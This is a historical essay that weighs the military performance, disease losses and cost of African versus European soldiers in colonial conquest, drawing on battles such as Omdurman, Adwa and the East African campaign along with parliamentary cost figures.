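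The army spent the night in an arc with its back to the Nile, behind a hedge of cut thorn bushes called a zeriba. At dawn about 14,000 Mahdists attacked across open ground. Churchill, who was there as a young cavalry officer, records in *The River War* that the attackers stopped about 800 yards from the British but got within 300 yards of the army's Sudanese troops. Burleigh, a Daily Telegraph correspondent, puts the closest approaches at 600 and 200 yards in *Khartoum Campaign, 1898*.

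The rifles probably explain most of this difference. The British had the Lee-Metford, a magazine rifle with smokeless cartridges. The Egyptian army still used the single-shot Martini-Henry, which was slower to fire and less accurate at long range.

The infantry mattered less than the guns at this stage. Burleigh reports that the Cameron Highlanders fired 34 rounds a man, while the whole Northumberland Fusiliers battalion fired only 1,200 rounds. Six Maxims at one corner of the zeriba fired 54,000 rounds, about the same number that 1,600 Camerons would have fired at 34 rounds each. He gives no matching count for the Sudanese battalions, so nobody can tell from his figures whether they needed more bullets than the British to stop the same attack.

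#### The crisis on Macdonald's front

At about nine o'clock Kitchener set off for the city, although much of the Mahdist army was still in the field. General Hunter, who commanded the Egyptian army's infantry, put Colonel Hector Macdonald's brigade of about 3,000 men at the rear, nearest the hills where thousands of Mahdists had disappeared. The brigade had three Sudanese battalions and one Egyptian, with eighteen guns and eight Maxims. Churchill explains that Hunter wanted his best brigade and most experienced commander where there might be danger.

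A gap opened between Macdonald and the rest of the army, and some 15,000 men attacked him from the south-west. According to Burleigh, Macdonald received an order to retire and refused because his men could not have outrun the enemy. As the attack weakened, another large force came down from the hills to the north. Macdonald moved his battalions one after another from one side of his line to the other. Enemy fire hit more than 120 of his men in twenty minutes during this move, but the enemy never broke into his line.

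Churchill and Burleigh disagree about who saved the brigade. In Churchill's account, the Sudanese were brave but fired wildly until they had barely three rounds left each. The Lincolnshire Regiment then arrived, fired about sixty rounds a man in disciplined volleys, and drove the attackers off. Burleigh thought the brigade had already saved itself, since no help could have reached it in time, and that the Lincolns only helped finish off a beaten enemy.

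Neither man was well placed to judge. Churchill was with the cavalry on the other side of the battlefield, so his description of the Sudanese must have come from others. Burleigh watched from a distant hill and made Macdonald the hero of his account. Kitchener praised the brigade's "greatest steadiness" in his despatch and mentioned the help it had received on both flanks, but as commander of the Egyptian army he was praising his own troops.

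The accounts are compatible on the main points. The Sudanese probably shot badly, but they also carried out a difficult manoeuvre under fire without breaking. Lamothe opens the chapter *Tea with the Khalifa* with Churchill's passage about the wild firing and objects to its implication that only the willpower of British officers held these battalions together. Macdonald's handling of the brigade mattered a great deal, but one colonel and a few British officers could not have moved four battalions under attack if the men had not been well drilled.

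The casualties followed the tasks. The table combines figures from Churchill and Burleigh, who put the army's total losses at 482 and about 524.

| Unit | What it did | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Eight British battalions | Held part of the zeriba against the first attack | 68 |
| 21st Lancers (British, under 400 men) | Charged a much larger hidden force | About 70 |
| Egyptian Camel Corps | Retreated across rocky ground to the river | 80 |
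| Macdonald's brigade | Fought off two attacks in the open | About 128 |

The British infantry lost about 1 per cent of its men behind the zeriba, and Macdonald's brigade, which was attacked in the open, lost about 4 per cent. No British infantry brigade faced such an attack, so the difference does not show that the Sudanese were worse soldiers.

The Egyptian battalions had less chance to prove themselves. Churchill writes that the commanders put an Egyptian brigade on the side of the zeriba where they did not want a heavy attack. Later in the day the 7th Egyptians began to waver, and Hunter ordered two companies of the 15th Egyptians to stand behind them with fixed bayonets. But the 2nd Egyptians, in Macdonald's brigade, fired careful volleys and ran to close a dangerous gap. The 2nd and 7th came from the same population and had the same rifles, so their training, their commanders and the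 troops beside them probably made the difference.

The battle on the Atbara river, five months earlier, is a fairer comparison because British, Egyptian and Sudanese battalions stormed the same fortified camp at the same time. The British had 125 men killed or wounded. The Egyptian army had 443, from a force roughly three times as large, so its casualty rate was slightly higher.

A third British brigade could have taken the place of Macdonald's, and with its better rifles it would probably have stopped the attack at longer range. The Sudanese were good enough that Kitchener did not need one. Lamothe's claim that Sudanese soldiers "effectively decided the Nile Campaign" is more convincing for the whole war than for this battle, because the Egyptian army had done most of the fighting on the way up the Nile in 1896 and 1897, before the first British brigade arrived.

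### Adwa, 1896

At Adwa, in northern Ethiopia, Italian soldiers and askari, the African soldiers who served Italy, were defeated together. General Oreste Baratieri, the governor of Italian Eritrea, had about 10,600 Italians and 7,100 askari. Emperor Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with rifles. Baratieri was running out of food, and the Italian prime minister was pressing him for a victory. His brigade commanders advised him to attack.

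On the night of 29 February, Baratieri sent three brigades towards a line of hills facing the Ethiopian camp and kept a fourth in reserve. General Albertone commanded the askari brigade, about 4,000 men with Italian officers and gunners. Baratieri's rough map put the name of Albertone's destination on the wrong hill. Albertone reached the place where Baratieri wanted him, learned from his guides that the hill of that name was several miles further on, and kept going. At dawn his brigade ran into the main Ethiopian army alone.

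The askari held out for about four hours before the Ethiopians overran them and captured Albertone. The Ethiopians pursued the survivors back to the mainly Italian brigades in the centre, which broke around midday. General Dabormida's brigade, also mainly Italian, had marched into a valley to the north and lost contact with the other brigades. It fought until late afternoon.

| | Italians | Askari |
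|---|---|---|
| Strength | 10,600 | 7,100 |
| Dead or missing | About 4,100 | About 2,000 |
| Wounded who got away | 470 | 958 |

These figures are approximate, and the count of askari is the less reliable. They suggest that 39 per cent of the Italians died or disappeared, compared with 28 per cent of the askari. This difference does not clearly show that the askari were braver or better soldiers. Many of them knew the way home and were used to the mountains, so fewer would have fallen behind and been lost in the retreat.

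The askari also had more to fear from capture than the Italians did. Menelik's side regarded the askari as traitors and cut off the right hand and left foot of about 800 of those it captured, while most Italian prisoners eventually went home. An askari therefore had a strong reason to keep fighting or to get away, whatever his training.

Both groups carried versions of the Vetterli, a rifle Italy was already replacing at home, so weapons do not explain much of the difference, but experience might. Some of the askari battalions had fought at Agordat in 1893, where about 2,400 men, nearly all of them askari, defeated more than 10,000 Mahdists. Many of the Italians had arrived only weeks before Adwa, in battalions the army had assembled from men of different regiments. They had poor boots for the rocky ground and hardly knew one another or their officers. Adwa therefore compares long-service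 local soldiers with improvised European units, and Italy's best regular regiments might have done better.

The Italian defeat at Adwa was mostly one of command and numbers, and it is weak evidence against the quality of either the Italian or the Eritrean infantry. Baratieri sent separate brigades by night into country he had mapped badly, against an army more than five times as large, and let the Ethiopians fight them one at a time. Menelik's army was also short of food and would probably have had to disperse within days if Baratieri had waited. A court martial later acquitted Baratieri of any crime but judged him unequal to his task.

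### East Africa, 1914–1918

In the East African campaign, the British first used European and Indian troops, then replaced most of them with Africans. The campaign came just after the conquest, but it too was a war for territory in tropical country with few roads, and most of the enemy's soldiers were askari.

When the war began, the King's African Rifles, Britain's regiment in East Africa, had only about 2,300 askari, according to Koller. Germany had a similar number, under Colonel Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck. Britain therefore sent for troops from India. In November 1914 about 8,000 men, nearly all Indian with one British regular battalion, landed at the port of Tanga. Lettow-Vorbeck, with about 1,000 men, most of them askari, drove them back to their ships in three days. They lost more than 800 men, against about 150 on his side, and left behind rifles, machine guns and about 600,000 rounds.

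Tanga showed that askari under competent officers could beat a much larger force of regulars, but it was not a fair test of Indian soldiers. Many of the battalions were among the Indian Army's weaker ones, the men had spent weeks on crowded ships, and their general had not scouted the town. Some units still fought well.

In February 1916, newly arrived white South Africans attacked a German position at Salaita Hill, near Kilimanjaro. Askari counter-attacked with bayonets, and the South Africans ran. An Indian battalion, the 130th Baluchis, covered their retreat. Both battles are imperfect comparisons because the askari were defending ground they knew against newcomers. But many askari were also at a disadvantage, since they still had old rifles whose black powder smoke gave away their position.

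#### Why the white troops left

General Jan Smuts, the South African politician who took command that month, had thousands of white South African infantry and horsemen. By September his columns had captured most of the colony's railways and its main port. They mostly forced the Germans to retreat and never trapped them. Supplies couldn't keep up, so the men marched on half rations through malarial country in the rains, and the tsetse fly killed their horses.

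The 9th South African Infantry had 1,135 men in February 1916 but only 116 fit for duty in October, although it had done little fighting. Between October and December the army evacuated some 12,000 to 15,000 sick men, most of them white South Africans. Indian battalions were also losing large numbers to malaria, and the armies in Mesopotamia and Palestine wanted them, so most had left by early 1918. Sickness was the main reason for the change, but not the only one.

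General Reginald Hoskins, who replaced Smuts in January 1917 and had been inspector-general of the King's African Rifles before the war, pushed hard to enlarge the regiment. By the end of the war it had 33,000 men. Koller also counts about 25,000 soldiers from West Africa. Britain had been slow to expand the regiment, partly because settlers and officials disliked training so many Africans to use modern weapons. South Africa's leaders objected even more strongly. They changed course only after trying to fight without the larger African force, so the decision is better evidence than an officer's opinion that Africans were the right men for the job.

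The 9th South African Infantry's losses give a rough idea of how many men Britain would have needed if it had kept relying on such units. At that rate of loss, keeping 1,000 fit men in the field for two years would have meant sending out nearly 3,000. The unit was one of the worst cases, and better food and medical care would have cut the rate. But even at half that rate, Britain would have had to keep shipping out new battalions when it badly needed men for the Western Front.

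#### What the African units achieved

African soldiers were also vulnerable to disease. In *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914–1918*, Hodges (1978) estimates that more than 10,000 of about 50,000 African troops on the British side died, or 20 per cent. This is higher than the death rate among many white units, but the comparison is misleading because the army sent sick white soldiers home before they died, while African soldiers stayed longer. Hodges also cites a Belgian doctor's figure for African troops under the Belgians, whose death rate was much lower, at 4 to 8 per cent in 1917–18.

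The carriers' death rates show that food, medical care and distance from home mattered as well as any resistance that people had acquired in childhood. The carriers came from much the same populations as the soldiers, and Hodges estimates that about 10 per cent of them died overall. Among the Belgians' porters, almost 25 per cent died. Deaths were most common among men who served for long periods far from home.

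The enlarged African army pushed the Germans out of their colony by the end of 1917. At Mahiwa that October, Lettow-Vorbeck's force of about 1,500 men inflicted about 2,700 casualties on a force more than three times as large, with Nigerian troops and the King's African Rifles suffering much of the loss. He then crossed into Portuguese Mozambique with fewer than 2,000 soldiers. In July 1918 his men routed several companies of the King's African Rifles that were fighting beside Portuguese troops at Nhamacurra. Two months later another of the regiment's units held its ground at Lioma and nearly trapped him. One would expect such mixed results from a regiment that had grown fourteenfold in four years and had few experienced officers.

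Hodges writes that the British overran German East Africa but did not defeat the German forces, which surrendered on 25 November 1918, after the armistice in Europe. By then Lettow-Vorbeck had about 155 Germans and 1,150 askari left. According to Koller, 14,000 askari served on the German side during the war, against 240,000 Entente soldiers from Europe, India and Africa.

That ratio of seventeen to one exaggerates the askari's achievement, because it counts everyone who served at any time and because a small army that only has to avoid capture needs fewer men than the army chasing it. The totals are also uncertain. The historian Marika Sherwood (2018) looked for reliable figures and found estimates of the number of soldiers ranging from 200,000 to a million, and Lettow-Vorbeck said that he had burned his own records. Still, no estimate makes the two sides close to equal.

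The African troops lasted longer than the white troops had, and they finished taking the colony. But Smuts had already captured the easier and more valuable part of it, the enemy was weaker and shorter of ammunition by 1917, and Hodges notes that rations and medical services had improved. The campaign is strong evidence that African units could stay in the field when white ones could not, but weaker evidence about which fought better in battle.

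### "Martial races"

Many colonial officers believed that certain peoples, whom they called "martial races", were born fighters, and they recruited from them when they could. The idea was strongest in the Indian Army, and officers carried it to Africa.

Churchill makes many such judgments in his account of Omdurman. He attributes the Sudanese battalions' poor shooting to their impulsive character, and contrasts the Egyptian cavalry, who would obey but lacked enthusiasm, with "sterner breeds". He credits the Mahdists with an inherited instinct for war. These remarks are good evidence of what a British officer believed in 1898, but not of why a battalion with older rifles and an enemy within 100 yards shot badly.

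Hunter's belief that the Sudanese were his best troops also tended to confirm itself. He therefore gave them the dangerous position and the guns, and their success there became further proof. The Egyptians, in the sheltered part of the line, had less chance to prove him wrong. Officers who commanded African units could also advance their careers by praising them, just as those who commanded British units had reasons to stress their men's volleys.

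Armies often abandoned these categories when they needed men. Burleigh mentions a common belief that black Sudanese made excellent infantry but poor horsemen. After Omdurman, Kitchener raised a squadron or two of black cavalry and took in former Mahdist soldiers. Hundreds volunteered, and Burleigh soon reported that they would charge well. Churchill counted 12,000 black riflemen at Omdurman in the army of the Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler. Men of similar origins fought on both sides, so their origins cannot explain who won.

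The same thing happened in East Africa, where the British formed a battalion of the King's African Rifles in 1917 largely from captured German askari. Germany had enlisted men from peoples it had fought in the 1890s, including the Hehe, who had destroyed a German column in 1891. Parsons has argued that, in British East Africa, a people's reputation as born soldiers often depended on whether its young men had better ways of earning money. If he is right, officers' judgments about which peoples made good soldiers partly reflected poverty.

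### Marching and knowing the country

African units had a clearer advantage between battles. The British infantry at Omdurman travelled much of the way by railway and steamer and fought for only a few hours. Even so, Burleigh lists about 330 sick men from its eight battalions on one island on 30 August, three days before the battle. They were a small share of the force, but the brigade that had been in the Sudan since early in the year had 213 of them, compared with 124 from the brigade that arrived in the summer. Disease also affected the Egyptian army, but Burleigh gives no equivalent figures for it.

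Kitchener sent the British home within weeks. Egyptian and Sudanese troops fought the remaining Mahdist forces, including an army in the east that took months to defeat. In November 1899 they caught and killed the Khalifa. A British division could have stayed, but it would have spent those months in the conditions that had made garrison duty and patrols so deadly elsewhere.

Local men were also better at pursuit. On the night after the battle, Egyptian cavalry chased the Khalifa south along the flooded Nile. They could not reach the steamer carrying their food, and turned back after about 35 miles. According to Churchill, 750 Arab irregulars, who travelled light and knew the country, got nearly 100 miles south of Khartoum. There they learned that the Khalifa had a two-day lead and a large escort, and gave up.

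Irregulars were far less dependable in an assault. On the day before the battle, about 3,000 of them advanced on a fortified village across the river. Most stopped 500 yards short, fired into the air and danced. The Jaalin, an Arab people who wanted revenge on the Khalifa, took the village house by house and lost about sixty men. Few of the irregulars were trained, and motive mattered more than training in this attack.

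At Adwa, Albertone's askari marched faster through the dark than the Italians. Their column cut across the path of an Italian brigade and delayed it for more than an hour. Speed over rough ground was an advantage, but that night it helped carry the askari too far ahead of the rest of the force.

African soldiers who could endure the climate did not always know the country. The Nigerians who fought in East Africa had probably survived malaria as children and were used to hot weather, but they were as foreign to the region as the South Africans and needed guides. African soldiers were also not hardy in every climate. Koller describes how Italy shipped some 2,700 Libyan soldiers to Sicily in 1915. So many died of pneumonia soon after landing that the army sent the survivors home without using them.

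Knowing the country also made it easier for askari to desert. About 3,000 of the 14,000 German askari deserted, and many of the 4,500 listed as missing probably did too. According to Koller, most of the Hehe, Ngoni and Gindo askari deserted when the fighting came near their homes, and then fought a guerrilla war against all the European armies.

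## What it would have cost to use Europeans instead

In East Africa, Britain stopped relying on white troops partly because too many fell sick too quickly. Using only Europeans throughout the conquest would have meant spending more money and losing more lives, and governments did not weigh the two in the same way.

### The price of one soldier

The best British figures come from ministers' answers in Parliament. According to Hansard (1904), the official record of debates, a British soldier in South Africa cost £144 a year, compared with £115 at Halifax in Nova Scotia. The war secretary explained that many of the men in South Africa were mounted, that the army there needed many transport animals and civilians to look after them, and that food and fodder cost more.

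The forces under the Colonial Office had 47,920 men and cost £3,378,560 a year, according to an answer in Hansard from Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, prime minister from 1905 to 1908. The South African Constabulary, a mostly white mounted police force, had 4,500 of these men and cost £1,317,755, or about £293 a man. The other men cost about £47 each. Many of them were African or Asian soldiers under British officers, but the total probably includes part-time volunteers, so £47 is probably too low for a full-time soldier.

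Britain began raising the West African Frontier Force in 1897. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, put its average cost at about £180,000 a year over its first four years, according to Hansard (1901). The force had roughly 2,500 to 3,000 men at the time, so it cost £60 to £72 a man each year, including the cost of the British officers.

In India, where Britain had long kept both British and Indian soldiers, an official estimate from 1894 put the yearly cost of a British soldier at 891 rupees and that of an Indian one at 343 (Hansard, 1903). Together, these figures suggest that a European cost two to five times as much as a local recruit. The French and Germans were also sure that Europeans cost more, and their example impressed the British. In 1920 a War Office officer who had been reading Charles Mangin, the French champion of a large West African army, wrote that Britain could find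 troops for service overseas in the same way "at far less cost" (Killingray, 1979, *The Idea of a British Imperial African Army*).

#### Where the money went

Pay accounted for little of the difference in cost between European and African soldiers. A British private earned a shilling a day, or about £18 a year, before allowances, and Hausa soldiers in British West Africa earned about the same. An ordinary askari in German East Africa earned about 20 to 30 rupees a month, or £16 to £24 a year. Ellis, in *The History of the First West India Regiment* (1885), compared British privates with Caribbean soldiers on ninepence a day. The lower rate saved less than £5 a man each year.

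Ellis, a major in the regiment, expected to save more on transport. Caribbean soldiers enlisted for twelve years, while British soldiers spent less time with their regiments, so the army was always paying to ship out replacements. It also had to ship sick men home. If a return passage to West Africa cost £20 and a soldier stayed for one year, his transport would have cost more than his pay for the year.

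Armies kept tours in West Africa short to protect the men, but this may have increased deaths. According to bioeconometrician's review of Philip Curtin's *Disease and Empire*, commanders sent home the Europeans who had survived their first year, who were the most likely to have gained some resistance to malaria. The newcomers who replaced them died at higher rates. An army that had to use Europeans might have learned to keep its survivors longer, which would have reduced both deaths and the number of passages needed.

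Food and porters could cost more than anything else once a column left the coast. On a march of ten days inland and ten back, a European might need four more porters than an African soldier. At ninepence a day each, the extra porters would cost three shillings a day, three times the soldier's pay. Near a port or a railway this cost almost disappeared.

A review from the Institute of Historical Research describes local recruits as "cheaper (and healthier) than white troops". Much of the saving came from their better health, since a soldier who stayed well needed fewer sea passages, less hospital care and no replacement.

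Ellis calculated that Britain could maintain six more Caribbean battalions, or 4,800 men, for £27,000 a year, less than £6 a man. He assumed that they would relieve British battalions, which would go home and each release 300 to 400 men into the reserve. The army would save money only if it actually released those men, and Ellis was arguing for the expansion of his own regiment.

#### Wars cost more than garrisons

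Nearly all these figures are for peacetime or for a mixture of peace and small campaigns. By the Africa Research Institute's figures, the South African War cost about £500 for every man who served. At £144 a year, a garrison soldier would have cost less than £400 over the two and a half years of the war.

Wars fought with African soldiers were still expensive. Colonel Willcocks had a little over 3,000 men in the Asante war of 1900, which Chamberlain expected to cost about £400,000. Britain recorded spending £195,893 on operations on the Gold Coast between 1895 and 1900, most of it on the expedition of 1895–96, which included British troops. That expedition was bloodless and lasted about two months, so it cost roughly as much per month as the war of 1900, and perhaps more.

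### Germany's two wars

Germany fought two large African wars at almost the same time, one mainly with troops from Germany and the other mainly with askari. The figures below are the ones usually cited, and those for African deaths are very uncertain.

| | South West Africa, 1904–08 | East Africa, 1905–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Main force | About 14,000 soldiers from Germany at the peak | About 2,500 askari and African police |
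| Others on the German side | Small African contingents, many civilian drivers | A few hundred Germans, thousands of irregulars and allies |
| Germans in the forces who died | About 1,440, nearly half of disease | 15 |
| Africans killed on the German side | No reliable total | 73 askari, 316 irregulars and allies |
| Cost | About 585 million marks (£29 million) | A small fraction of that |
| Deaths among the peoples they fought | Perhaps 40,000 to 65,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama | 75,000 by the German count, up to 300,000 by later ones |

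The war in South West Africa, now Namibia, began in January 1904, when the Herero, a cattle-keeping people, rose against settlers who were taking their land and herds. Germany had fewer than 1,000 soldiers in the colony. In March the Herero destroyed most of a German patrol at Owikokorero. Ten of its eleven officers were killed or wounded, according to *German Combat Casualties During the Herero War*, and the dead included men with about ten years' experience of the country. Germany could send replacements much faster than they could gain that experience.

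General Lothar von Trotha arrived with reinforcements, defeated the Herero at the Waterberg plateau in August and drove the survivors into the desert, where his troops kept them from the waterholes. In October he ordered his men to shoot any Herero found in the colony. Many of those who later surrendered died in prison camps. The Nama, further south, rose the same month. They had perhaps 2,000 fighters, most of them mounted and armed with modern rifles, and kept a German army several times as large fighting for more than two years.

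Until then, Hendrik Witbooi, the best-known Nama leader, had supplied men for Germany's campaign against the Herero. When he changed sides, the Germans disarmed the Witbooi soldiers still serving in their forces and deported them to Togo. Using local fighters was therefore a risk as well as a saving, though settlers' demands for land had done much to create that risk.

In July 1905, people in the Matumbi hills of German East Africa rose against forced cotton growing, and the revolt spread across the south of the colony. It is called Maji Maji after the water (*maji* in Swahili) that prophets gave the fighters to protect them from bullets. At the end of August, thousands of fighters attacked the fort at Mahenge, which a German officer held with a small garrison of askari and two machine guns. The guns killed hundreds. After a few such defeats, the rebels turned to guerrilla war. The Germans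 responded by burning villages and crops, and most of the dead were victims of the famine that followed.

#### How much the soldiers explain

Germany spent many times as much on the war against the Herero and Nama as on the Maji Maji war, and lost nearly a hundred times as many Germans. The origin of the troops was one reason among several. The Herero and Nama had far better firearms than most of the Maji Maji fighters. South West Africa is largely desert and dry grassland, so the army had to import food and fodder and haul much of it inland with oxen. In East Africa, the askari and their allies lived off plundered farms. Von Trotha also wanted to destroy the Herero, and negotiating in 1904 would have shortened the war.

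Kuss (2017), in *German colonial wars and the context of military violence*, compares these two wars with Germany's campaign in China in 1900–01 and rejects the view that they were early steps towards the Nazi genocides. She attributes much of their character to local conditions. The death tolls support her on at least one point, because they show that askari under German officers could take part in killing on the same scale as soldiers from Germany.

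The comparison does give an idea of what Germans would have cost in East Africa. South West Africa was healthy by African standards. Disease killed about 690 soldiers there in over three years, or fewer than 20 per 1,000 a year. If 2,500 Germans had replaced the askari in 1905 and died at the rate of the French in the western Sudan, 280 per 1,000, about 700 would have died each year. At the South West African war's cost of roughly 14,000 marks a man each year, they would have cost some 35 million marks a year.

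In South West Africa, Germany accepted larger losses than that and spent far more money. It could probably have afforded a German army in East Africa too, but the army could not have arrived in time. The revolt spread over an area larger than England within weeks, while most of Germany's spare colonial troops were on the other side of the continent. The askari were already in forts like Mahenge. Germany did send marines, but they arrived after the first attacks had failed and did little of the inland fighting.

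### Replacing 52,000 men

In 1910, the permanent forces in the Portuguese and Belgian colonies, French West Africa and the main British tropical colonies totaled about 52,000 men. The table shows how many would have died each year if all of them had been Europeans. The figures are simple arithmetic on published death rates, not a historian's estimate.

| Death rate per 1,000 a year | Where the rate comes from | Deaths a year among 52,000 |
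|---|---|---|
| 280 | The French on campaign in the western Sudan, 1880s | About 14,600 |
| 30 | The French garrison of Madagascar, 1897 | About 1,560 |
| 5 | The same garrison, 1913 | About 260 |

The highest rate comes from an army doctor, Gustave Reynaud, whom Cohen cites in a note to *Malaria and French Imperialism*. Campaigns there usually followed the dry season, so the rate over a full year could have been higher. Many of the French there were officers and sergeants, and privates might have done worse. The two lower rates are Curtin's, as bioeconometrician reports them.

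During the conquest the true figure would have been somewhere between 1,560 and 14,600, because no colonial army was on campaign all the time and few newly conquered districts were as safe as a barracks. According to 1914-1918-online's *Colonial policy, colonial conflicts and war before 1914*, there were 61 punitive expeditions in German East Africa between 1891 and 1897, nearly nine a year, but colonial troops were otherwise almost always absent from the hinterland. This suggests that in most months a minority of the army was in the field.

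If a tenth of the men had been on campaign at any time, and the rest in barracks with the death rate of 1897, about 2,900 would have died each year. With a quarter on campaign, the number rises to 4,800, and with half, to about 8,100. A quarter seems a reasonable guess for the 1890s. At 4,800 deaths a year, twenty years of war would have killed about 96,000 Europeans, almost exactly the number of soldiers the French army lost in Algeria between 1831 and 1851.

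That total is too high in some ways. The colonial armies were smaller in the 1880s than in 1910, and some of the 52,000 were already European. French West Africa had a much larger proportion of Europeans than the British colonies. Better hygiene would also have brought the rates down, and a few good European battalions might have replaced a larger number of poorly trained Portuguese conscripts.

Counting only deaths leaves out the sick, however. If two men had gone home as invalids for every one who died, armies would have needed about 14,400 replacements a year to keep 52,000 Europeans in Africa. The British army enlisted only about 35,000 recruits in an ordinary year, and Ellis wrote in 1885 that people were complaining daily that it could not find enough. Four countries together could have supplied the replacements, but most of the burden would have fallen on the two smallest, Portugal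 and Belgium.

Replacing African soldiers with Europeans would have saved some African lives, though governments hardly counted African deaths. In West Africa, far more Europeans would have died than Africans would have been saved. According to Curtin's figures, fevers in Sierra Leone killed 41 per cent of British soldiers each year between 1816 and 1837, but only 0.2 per cent of African troops.

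#### The bill for each country

A European at the South African rate of £144 cost about £80 more than a soldier of the West African Frontier Force. Applying this difference to the forces of 1910 gives the following rough sums.

| Power | Men | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 16,333 | £1.3 million |
| Portugal | 15,600 | £1.25 million |
| France (West Africa only) | 11,890 | £0.95 million |
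| Britain (seven colonies) | 8,156 | £0.65 million |

Britain's share would have been about 1 per cent of what it spent on its army and navy. France could also have paid. Its extra cost would have been a little over half of 1 per cent of government spending, although Alexopoulou and Frankema cite an estimate by the economist Élise Huillery that the army in French West Africa took only 0.24 per cent on average between 1844 and 1957. The main finding of *Un Empire bon marché* ("An Empire on the Cheap"), a recent economic history, is that the whole French empire cost French taxpayers only about 0.5 per cent of national income a year between 1833 and 1939, according to a review by the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer (2026).

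Portugal was in a much worse position. It sent its colonies about £200,000 a year between 1878 and 1913, and Alexopoulou and Frankema put such transfers at about 2.5 per cent of the state budget. That implies a budget of around £8 million, of which 18 per cent went to the armed forces. Paying for European soldiers in Angola and Mozambique would have taken about a sixth of the budget and nearly doubled military spending.

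All these sums are probably too low, because a soldier in the tropics needed more sea passages, hospital beds and porters than one in South Africa. If each European had cost £293, as a member of the South African Constabulary did, the extra bill for all four powers would have been nearly £12 million instead of about £4 million. Britain and France could still have paid their shares, but Portugal would have had to spend over 40 per cent of its budget.

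### Who had to agree

A rich government could have paid for a European army in Africa, but it would have had to ask its parliament for the money. Governments that used African soldiers often did not have to ask.

In British West Africa the colonies paid for their own African troops out of customs duties and other local revenue. Winston Churchill, then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, told the Commons that such troops cost Parliament nothing directly, except in Northern Nigeria, where part of Britain's grant towards the colony's budget went to its regiment (Hansard, 1906). The colonies contributed nothing, however, towards the War Office's troops in West Africa, which cost £226,900 in 1904–05 (Hansard, 1906). Replacing African regiments with British battalions would have moved the whole bill from the colonies' budgets to the War Office's, where any member of Parliament could object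 to it.

Frankema and van Waijenburg, in *From Coast to Hinterland*, describe how Britain and France, reluctant to spend much domestic tax revenue on their empires, pressed the colonies to pay their own way as soon as they could. Britain turned part of the cost of conquest into colonial debt, so African taxpayers helped pay for it. The French treasury paid for the army in West Africa whether its soldiers were African or European. France therefore saved money by using African soldiers because they cost less, while Britain's saving came partly from charging the colonies.

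Portugal divided responsibility for its troops as Britain did. A decree of 1901 made Lisbon responsible for regiments from Portugal and, at least in theory, made the colonies responsible for their own. Officers warned Norton de Matos that ending forced recruitment in Angola would burden Portuguese soldiers and taxpayers. They were defending a system that gave them cheap men, but judging by the figures above, they were right about the expense.

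After 1893, Belgium's constitution forbade the government to send Belgian soldiers to the Congo unless they volunteered, and the state kept the colony's accounts separate from its own. To replace the Congo's army with Belgians, the government would have had to find more than 16,000 volunteers in a country of about seven million people and charge their wages to the Congo. A European army looks less likely there than in any other large colony.

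#### Conquests that nobody had approved

Northern Nigeria shows how much an official could do with troops he already had. In early 1903 Frederick Lugard, its British high commissioner, sent about 700 African soldiers with a few dozen British officers and sergeants to take Kano and Sokoto, the chief cities of the Sokoto Caliphate. The Colonial Office had not authorised the war and learned of the preparations largely from the press. It disliked the plan but gave way because it feared that calling off the expedition would look weak. Lugard took both cities within about two months.

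British taxpayers paid part of the cost of Lugard's soldiers. *The White Man in Nigeria*, a book of the time included in the American Historical Association's *The White Man's Burden*, repeats a claim that more than half of the British grant to Northern Nigeria went to the Frontier Force. Its writer wanted more money and could not believe that the public would refuse it. Parliament had voted the grant to run a colony, and Lugard did not need a separate vote to start a war. Sending seven hundred British infantry would have required troopships, a War Office decision and probably a parliamentary debate.

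French officers took this freedom much further. In 1898 Captains Paul Voulet and Julien Chanoine set out towards Lake Chad with vague orders and little money. They had fewer than a dozen Europeans, about 70 African regulars, some 400 irregulars and hundreds of porters they had forced to come. They promised the irregulars a share of the captives instead of proper wages. The column massacred the people of whole towns, and when Paris sent Colonel Klobb to take command, Voulet had him shot. A few days later African soldiers in the column killed both captains. The remaining officers went on to take Zinder, in present-day Niger, which France kept.

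Few ministers would have given two captains several hundred French conscripts on such terms. The mission was possible because its men cost little and nobody in France would miss them.

#### What voters would put up with

Curtin found that people in Britain and France paid little attention to deaths from disease during the Scramble, the rush for African territory in the 1880s and 1890s. According to bioeconometrician's summary, those who noticed at all looked at the total number of deaths rather than the rate. When the public complained about the army's hospitals in 1882 and 1900, critics blamed the doctors for neglecting sick men and did not ask why so many had fallen ill. Defeat was more dangerous for a politician than deaths from disease. Curtin thought Wolseley's failure to save Gordon at Khartoum damaged Gladstone's government in 1885.

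This evidence partly supports the view that Europeans could have replaced African soldiers. If voters did not mind 4,800 deaths in Madagascar, they might have accepted more. But Curtin was explaining indifference to the deaths of "a few thousand soldiers", and African recruitment was one reason the number was so low. Without it, many more Europeans would have died, and voters might have objected. After Madagascar, France did not send another regiment of conscripts like the 200th to conquer a tropical colony.

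Two votes on Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, show roughly where the political limit on using European troops was. France had sent a large, mostly European force there, and in March 1885, after a retreat from the town of Lang Son, the Chamber of Deputies brought down Jules Ferry's government. That December the Chamber agreed to keep funding Tonkin by only four votes, 274 to 270. France had several tens of thousands of troops there at the time, and it came close to giving up a nearly complete conquest.

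In Germany, the Reichstag refused a further 29 million marks for the war in South West Africa in December 1906. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, dissolved the parliament and fought the election largely on the colonial war. The Social Democrats, who had opposed the money, fell from 81 seats in 1903 to 43, and the new Reichstag approved it. Voters had backed an expensive war in which about 1,400 German soldiers had died. But the government had been fighting for nearly three years by then, and German prestige was at stake, as British prestige had been in South Africa, so neither vote shows that a parliament would have approved the full cost at the start.

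#### Soldiers whom Europe wanted at home

Besides the expense and the deaths, sending European troops to Africa left fewer of them for other places. When Britain and Russia nearly went to war over Afghanistan in 1885, Curtin notes, people asked why British troops were in Africa instead of defending India. Ellis made the same complaint that year about Europe. Whenever a colonial war broke out, he wrote, the army hurriedly sent out battalions that it had to fill up with men from other units, which threw the whole military into disorder. Germany, which had few colonies, could keep its army corps at home.

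France felt the shortage of men most, because its population had almost stopped growing while Germany's was still rising. In *La Force noire* (1910), Mangin proposed to make up for this by recruiting large numbers of West Africans to fight for France, in Europe if necessary. A plan to send another 10,000 Frenchmen to the Niger would have had little chance at that time. The shortage was less pressing in the 1880s and early 1890s, when France took most of the western Sudan, but the loss of Alsace-Lorraine in 1871 had already made many deputies hostile to colonial wars that drew troops away from the German frontier.

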